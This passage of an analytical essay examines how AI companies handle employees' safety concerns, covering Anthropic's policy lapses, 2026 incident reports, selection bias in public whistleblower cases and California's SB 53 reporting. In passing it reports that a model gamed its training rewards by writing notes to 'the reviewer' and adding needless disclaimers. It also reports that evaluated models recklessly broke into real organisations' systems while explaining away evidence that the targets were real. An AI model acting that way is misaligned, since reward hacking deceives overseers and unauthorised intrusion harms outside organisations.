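Three of the four corrections changed the policy's text, and only the third mainly changed how staff worked. Changing the text can be sensible, because a deadline that forces staff to rush a test may make the test worse. But a company that rewrites a rule after failing to meet it makes compliance easier without necessarily making its models safer.

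Anthropic also assessed the severity of the lapses itself. Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) concluded that all of them posed "minimal risk" and that the company needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. The review found the lapses, and an internal report on the models' capabilities had already recorded the weak testing methods. Anthropic did not say which employees first noticed each problem or when its board found out.

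Anthropic already had an anonymous channel for reporting such lapses. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* announced it in May 2024, with reports going to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Anthropic does not attribute any of the four findings to such a report, perhaps because the channel played no part or because the company was protecting whoever used it. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an updated reporting policy, which added channels and let staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

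Outside the company, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that Anthropic may have abandoned one of its earliest promises when it released Claude Opus 4, an alleged lapse that was not on the company's list. A later update to the article explained that a document linked from Anthropic's version history did discuss the change, although the version history page itself did not highlight it. Staff need to hear about changes like this as much as the public does, because they can report a broken promise only while it is still in the policy.

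### Early warnings in the 2026 incident reports

Anthropic's 2026 reports include problems that staff caught before any known harm. In February, staff training a model called Mythos Preview noticed that it was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even for tasks that did not mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these as signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a version that had not learned the behaviour, and changed the training tasks.

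In early April Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It directed a company-wide effort to strengthen them, and this work took priority over research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

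This is the clearest published case of staff getting a company to make an expensive change before a disaster. The security team could direct other people's work, whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner could only write a memo about security at OpenAI and hope a director would act on it. But Anthropic published its account after its models had broken into other organisations' systems, when it had good reason to show how careful it had been. It also admitted that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run with outside partners, where the break-ins happened.

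The same post describes cases in which Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms, leaving the tasks in use for longer than they should have been. By contrast, OpenAI had given metrics more weight than human testers in 2025. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Requiring reviewers to give a written reason would also let someone else check their judgement.

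Anthropic acted quickly once it knew about the break-ins. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, and that on 23 July Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. It found worrying transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. It had identified three incidents by the 24th, notified its evaluation partner and began contacting the affected organisations on the 27th, and told the public on the 30th.

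But the earliest of those incidents dated from April, so the delay was in detecting them. Staff found a fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, questioned the company's confidence that its monitoring would catch a badly misbehaving model, because the company had found these incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

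Anthropic said that neither it nor its partner had known about the faulty setup that left the models connected to the internet. An employee may still have warned that this could happen. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar said that Anthropic had not fully answered several questions, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that it was at risk of such an incident. METR may be able to find out, because its agreement with Anthropic lets employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. A similarly clear permission would have helped Korbak at OpenAI.

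Early company accounts can also be wrong. In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation after further analysis. It found the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote.

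From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not work on conversations that contractors held with its models to provide training feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers never saw the flagged conversations. An internal channel could hardly have helped while the people who might have reported the fault could not see it. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that its own teams and deliberate safety tests did not explain, finding no clearly concerning misuse.

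These accounts come mainly from Anthropic, and Google has no known equivalent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is part of a plan to publish such reports more often. The reports would be more useful for judging internal channels if each included the date someone first noticed the problem, that person's role, and the date a decision-maker heard about it, none of which would require naming anyone.

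### No published count of reports

No AI developer is known to have published how many noncompliance reports it has received, how many it upheld or how many led to a change. Anthropic does publish exact figures on other subjects. For example, it says on its transparency pages that it sent 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026.

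Companies could reasonably worry that publishing the number of reports would reveal who made them. If a company announced that it had received one report in a quarter, managers might guess who wrote it. Annual totals, rounded if necessary, would reduce that risk. Large developers should already have many of the figures, since SB 53 requires them to share employees' reports with their directors every quarter. The public summaries due from California's Attorney General in 2027 will cover only reports that reached that office, so they will not replace totals from the companies.

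Without a count, the public has to rely on the failures that companies choose to describe. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which covers dangers from its models and mistakes in its safety work, described several, including training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and running unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Zvi thought Anthropic had revealed a lot it did not have to, and took this as mildly good news, assuming it had not left out the worst. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed the introduction of these reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

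An outside reviewer could test Zvi's assumption by comparing the published failures with Anthropic's internal log of employee reports. Anthropic's policy allows its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors, to request an external review of a *Risk Report*. According to Zvi, the Trust had not requested one for the August edition.

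## Why publicly known cases are not a fair sample

Devin Kim lost his job at xAI in September 2025, but the public heard his accusations only when he sued in June 2026. Six days before he filed, the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI developers. Its entry on xAI's whistleblowing record listed only a 2025 leak about a project that used videos of employees' faces to train Grok, and mentioned no dismissal of anyone who had complained about safety.

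Selection bias arises when the cases people can see differ systematically from all the cases that exist. To learn how often internal channels work, a researcher would have to compare the known cases with the total number of concerns raised, public or not. No AI developer is known to have published that total.

### How a case becomes public

A case usually becomes public through a dismissal, a resignation, a lawsuit, a leak, a disaster or a report by the company. Each of these exposes some kinds of concern more than others.

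Dismissals tend to make the most bitter disputes public, because dismissed employees have a grievance and no longer have a job to protect. Employees whose managers listened to their concerns have little reason to contact a reporter.

Public resignations overrepresent people who can afford to leave and whose job titles will attract attention. They also overrepresent broad complaints. Jan Leike and Jacob Coxon could explain in a few posts why they thought their employers had the wrong priorities, but an engineer who quits over a badly configured server might have to reveal confidential details to explain the problem.

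A lawsuit can make an employee's concern public only if a law covers the complaint, a lawyer is willing to take the case and the public can read the court's files. Some of the most useful documents come from lawsuits brought by someone other than the employee who raised the concern. Ilya Sutskever's memo about Sam Altman came out because Elon Musk sued OpenAI, and Meta employees' messages about romantic chatbots came out because New Mexico sued Meta. Similar documents may exist at companies that nobody has sued.

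Leaks are more likely to involve material that a journalist can sum up in a headline. The anonymous disclosures that AIWI has collected include a 200-page Meta document that permitted chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors, and reports that OpenAI had cut its safety testing of major models from months to days. Whether people leak also depends on how likely they are to be caught. According to AIWI, insiders disclosed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. It could compare news articles with internal messages, emails and documents to work out which employees had seen the leaked information.

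After a disaster, reporters, investigators and lawyers look for earlier warnings. Robbie Miller's email about Uber's self-driving cars became famous because one of the cars killed a woman five days later. If the car had missed her, the email would have been just as accurate, but few people outside Uber would have read it.

Company reports supply most of the known successes, such as Anthropic's transfer of engineers to security work, but the company chooses what to include.

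### What stays hidden

Suppose a tester tells her manager that a test environment has an accidental internet connection, and the manager disconnects it the next day. The internal channel has worked as it should. There is no dismissal, lawsuit or headline, and perhaps no record beyond a closed ticket. If quiet fixes like this are common, the public cases make internal channels look worse than they are.

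Other missing cases have the opposite effect, because they involve concerns that were never resolved or made public. Some staff drop a concern, or never raise it, out of fear. In *Call on AI Companies*, part of AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one insider expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Others did not know how their company's system worked and felt uncomfortable asking.

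Money can also keep people quiet. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without showing a good reason, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that they could lose valuable future payouts if dismissed. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that if releasing a model makes everyone at the company richer, an employee who delays the release costs colleagues money too.

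A settlement can hide a concern that an employee pursued, because the employee may have to promise silence about both the concern and the settlement. The case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, shows how strong such a promise can be, although her dispute with the company was not mainly about AI. She signed a non-disparagement agreement and later published a memoir. Meta then obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Few people would know about the agreement if she had not written the book.

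The public cases leave out concerns that were fixed quietly, which makes internal channels look worse than they are, but they also leave out concerns that were abandoned or settled, which has the opposite effect. Nobody can tell from the public cases which group is larger.

### The arithmetic

Let *r* be the share of concerns that a company resolves. Let *a* be the chance that a resolved concern becomes public, and *b* the chance that an unresolved one does. The concerns that are both resolved and public then make up a share *ra* of all concerns, and those that are unresolved and public make up a share (1 − *r*)*b*. The resolved share of public cases is:

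*ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*)

Two hypothetical companies each receive 1,000 concerns from their employees. The first has a good internal channel and resolves 80% of them, while the second resolves 30%.

| | Good channel | Bad channel |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved concerns | 800 | 300 |
| Chance that a resolved concern becomes public (*a*) | 1% | 3.1% |
| Resolved concerns that become public | 8 | about 9 |
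| Unresolved concerns | 200 | 700 |
| Chance that an unresolved concern becomes public (*b*) | 30% | 10% |
| Unresolved concerns that become public | 60 | 70 |
| Resolved share of public cases | about 12% | about 12% |

An outsider would see 68 public cases at the first company and about 79 at the second, with roughly one in eight ending well at each. The outsider couldn't tell from those figures that the first company resolves far more of its employees' concerns than the second, and might well conclude that both channels are terrible.

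Collecting ten times as many public cases would let the outsider estimate the 12% more precisely, but not work out *r*. That also requires the ratio of *b* to *a*, which is how many times more likely an unresolved concern is to become public than a resolved one. If both kinds are equally likely to become public, the company resolves 12% of concerns. If unresolved concerns are three times as likely to become public, it resolves about 29%. If they are ten times as likely, it resolves 57%, and if they are 30 times as likely, 80%. There is no good published estimate of this ratio for any AI company.

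A company can also improve its public record without resolving any more concerns. Suppose the second company gets much better at catching leakers, so that only 1% of its unresolved concerns become public instead of 10%. It still leaves 700 concerns unresolved, but the public hears about only seven. Resolved concerns now make up 57% of its public cases, so the company appears to have reformed. Publishing more success stories would raise *a* and have a similar effect.

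Even a company's true value of *r* can mislead, because it covers only the concerns that staff raise, and it can be high even when they are afraid to speak up. Suppose employees at a third company notice 1,000 dangers but dare to mention only the 100 least awkward ones, and their managers fix 90 of those. The company can truthfully announce that it resolves 90% of concerns, while 910 of the dangers remain.

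### Which companies, countries and employees appear most often

AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, of which six name the whistleblower and 16 are anonymous. The cases involve seven companies, according to AIWI's *AI and Tech Whistleblowers Stories*. Six of the anonymous cases involve OpenAI and five involve xAI, together more than two thirds of the 16. None involves Google, despite its long history of disputes with staff over AI.

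OpenAI may have more public cases than its competitors because it has more problems or treats critics worse. But it also makes ChatGPT, so disputes there attract news coverage. In 2024 it released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it, and in 2026 the Musk trial made some of its executives' private messages public. Each of these would raise the number of known cases even if OpenAI handled concerns as well as its competitors do. A fair comparison would require at least the number of staff at each company and some idea of how likely their concerns were to become public.

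Chinese developers are almost absent from the publicly known cases. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation, disputes over secrecy agreements or internal leaks at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Its only entry for Alibaba does not concern AI. In 2021 an employee accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, and posted about it on the company's intranet after her internal complaints had no result. The post spread across Chinese social media. Alibaba fired the manager, but later also dismissed the woman and ten other employees who had publicised her accusation. A concern about a language model would be much less likely to attract that kind of attention, and an engineer who remembers what happened to her might prefer to say nothing.

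The Institute does not explain the empty entries. Staff may have raised few concerns, managers may have resolved the ones they heard, or censorship and fear may have kept concerns private. Researchers who work mainly in English may also miss reports in Chinese. Conditions in China cannot fully explain the empty entries, because the Institute also found nothing at the French developer Mistral.

Lists of whistleblowers in other industries have similar gaps. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, including intelligence and energy. About 73% took place in the United States, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to the lists they used.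 At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed, and about four fifths of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives.

In that sample, 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, whereas 73% of AIWI's published cases are anonymous. The figures cover different periods and industries, but much of the gap probably comes from how each group found its cases. Lists of famous whistleblowers mostly contain people whose names are known, while AIWI searched news reports for unnamed insiders.

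The same problem affects the study's finding that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Retaliation makes a case more dramatic and gives the person a reason to go public, so people who suffer it are more likely to appear on such lists. A sample of famous cases therefore can't establish the risk for an AI researcher who makes an ordinary internal report, which could be far lower.

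Among AI company staff, the known cases lean towards safety researchers, managers and executives. These people often understand the danger well, know journalists or lawyers, and can afford to go without a salary for a while. Contractors usually have less protection, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats whether to extend whistleblower protections to them as a central question. Staff whose right to stay in a country depends on their job also have more to lose than most.

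A few people appear in the publicly known cases only because they could stay anonymous. In one of AIWI's cases, more than 30 current and former annotation workers at xAI, who label training data, reported that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. Few workers in such jobs could afford a lawsuit like Kim's.

### What individual cases can still prove

A single well-documented case can prove that a particular failure or success is possible. The message that closed Shane Jones's security report proves that a large company's incident system can reject a warning about an AI product without sending it to anyone responsible for that product. OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update proves that a company can give favourable test results more weight than the doubts of experienced testers. Anthropic's security effort shows that a company can stop most work on new features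 when its security staff are worried enough.

Cases like these can refute a claim that something never happens. If the documents are complete enough, they can also show where a warning stopped, which may be all a company needs to know. A company can tell its security desk where to forward AI reports without first learning how often such desks turn them away, because the fix costs almost nothing. An expensive change, such as giving an independent office the power to halt releases, is harder to justify without knowing roughly how common the problem is.

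Public cases are much weaker evidence for claims that something happens "usually", "rarely" or "increasingly". In AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, the 16 anonymous AI safety cases from March 2025 to February 2026 outnumber the named cases that AIWI documented over almost a decade. Anonymous reporting may well be growing, but AIWI selected both groups, and a different selection from the more than 70 cases it reviewed could have changed the comparison. Far more people also worked on AI in 2025 than a decade earlier, and far more journalists wrote about them.

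AIWI also reports that all six named whistleblowers tried internal channels first and that some change at the company followed in every case. These six selected cases are weak evidence of what happened to other insiders' warnings, since a warning that changed nothing is less likely to become well known. "Some change" is also an easy standard to meet. Jones is one of the six, although Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer.

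Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80% made their last report to an outsider. Earlier research that did not rely on famous cases also found that whistleblowers tend to move from insiders to outsiders, so the pattern is less likely to come only from the choice of cases. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their method leaves out unsuccessful reports and wrongdoing that nobody reported. They partly made up for this by collecting information on colleagues who knew about the wrongdoing and kept quiet.

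### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* has three indicators on whistleblowing: how much of a company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated staff who raised concerns. Seven independent experts review the evidence, although not all of them grade every subject.

The Institute judged the quality of each policy by scoring 29 features from 0 to 10, including anonymous two-way communication, deadlines for replying and protection for people who report breaches of a safety framework. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Alibaba and Mistral each averaged 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai each averaged zero.

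One of the 29 features is whether a company regularly measures the outcomes of internal reports, how long investigations take, the share of reports that are anonymous, the number of appeals, cases of retaliation and how satisfied the people who reported were. These figures would come close to supplying the missing total of concerns raised internally. All nine companies scored zero, but the Institute gave zero wherever it had no information, so some may collect these figures privately. The Institute notes that large companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems, such as Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens, publish yearly statistics, which AI developers could also do.

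Part of the Institute's evidence comes from a 35-question survey that it emailed to the nine companies on 20 April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. The other four did not, as Axios also reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the detailed whistleblowing questions, saying nothing had changed since the previous year, which left answers from three companies. The survey asked each company to describe its own rules, so even a full set of replies would not show whether employees trusted those rules.

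The indicator on how companies treat staff has a different weakness. The Institute treats having few public leaks as part of good practice, reasoning that the company has dealt with problems internally. But leaks may also be rare because employees are too frightened to talk, or because the company has become good at catching those who do. The indicator also mixes very different disputes. One recent entry for Google concerns a sales employee who reported her manager for making sexual remarks to clients. A London tribunal dismissed her claims.

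A better idea in the same description is that a company should run at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". The Institute's entries for the nine companies mention no such survey.

### Surveys of AI company staff

AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey for employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. According to its web page, the survey asks which concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking, which channels they would use and how companies evaluate the concerns staff report. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer. AIWI plans to publish a report, but the page gives no results or sample size.

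The respondents are volunteers, whom AIWI says it recruits through "verified entry points" that it does not describe further. It says it then checks for impostors by asking questions only an insider could answer and looking for contradictory replies. These checks may keep outsiders away, but they do not make the respondents typical. People with a grievance may be especially keen to answer, and the most frightened may not dare. AIWI also promises on the page to collect no metadata, yet lists metadata on survey completion among its checks for fake respondents, a contradiction that a security researcher deciding whether to trust the survey might well notice.

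Much larger surveys cover different people and different questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers on their attitudes to the technology. It does not show how many employees of a particular company told a manager about a danger, or what the manager did.

A company could get a useful estimate by having an outside organisation survey a random sample of its staff. Suppose that of 400 employees who answer, 100 had a serious safety concern in the past year, 60 raised it and 30 say the company resolved it. The company would have resolved 50% of the concerns that staff raised and 30% of all those they had. Because only 60 people raised a concern, the first figure would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. That is still precise enough to distinguish a company that resolves 80% of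 concerns from one that resolves 30%.

The estimate would depend on people answering honestly and on most of the chosen employees taking part. Two people might also describe the same concern, and an employee might call a concern unresolved even though a manager had investigated it and disagreed. Asking whether anyone had explained the decision would help distinguish a rejected concern from an ignored one.

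### California's reports from 2027

The Attorney General's annual summaries under SB 53 will be the first official figures. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's list of agency reports.

The California act requires the information in the Attorney General's reports to be anonymised and combined, and forbids including anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or an employee's confidentiality. It does not require separate totals for each company, or figures on how many warnings proved correct. If few employees have reported concerns, the Attorney General may have to leave out most of the details to protect them. Journalists will not be able to get those details through a public records request, because the act exempts the employees' individual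 reports.

The total will also leave out anyone who told only a manager or went to a federal agency. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the act protects reports to "the Attorney General" but does not make clear whether that means the state's or the federal one. Staff who read it differently may send similar warnings to different offices.

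Employees who write to the state are probably not typical either. Most people would try a manager first, so the Attorney General is likely to hear mainly from employees who were dissatisfied with their company's response. The figures will therefore share the bias of press reports, though perhaps less strongly, because an employee can write to the state without attracting publicity.

A total of zero in January would be especially hard to interpret. It could mean that companies had resolved every serious concern, that staff were afraid, that few of them knew about the new law, or that no danger had met the law's high threshold.

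A second set of figures may help. From the same date, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Developers have to report these incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If the state records many incidents and almost no employee reports, legislators could ask the companies whether anyone had warned them. The companies' quarterly reports to their directors would be the best place to look for the answer.
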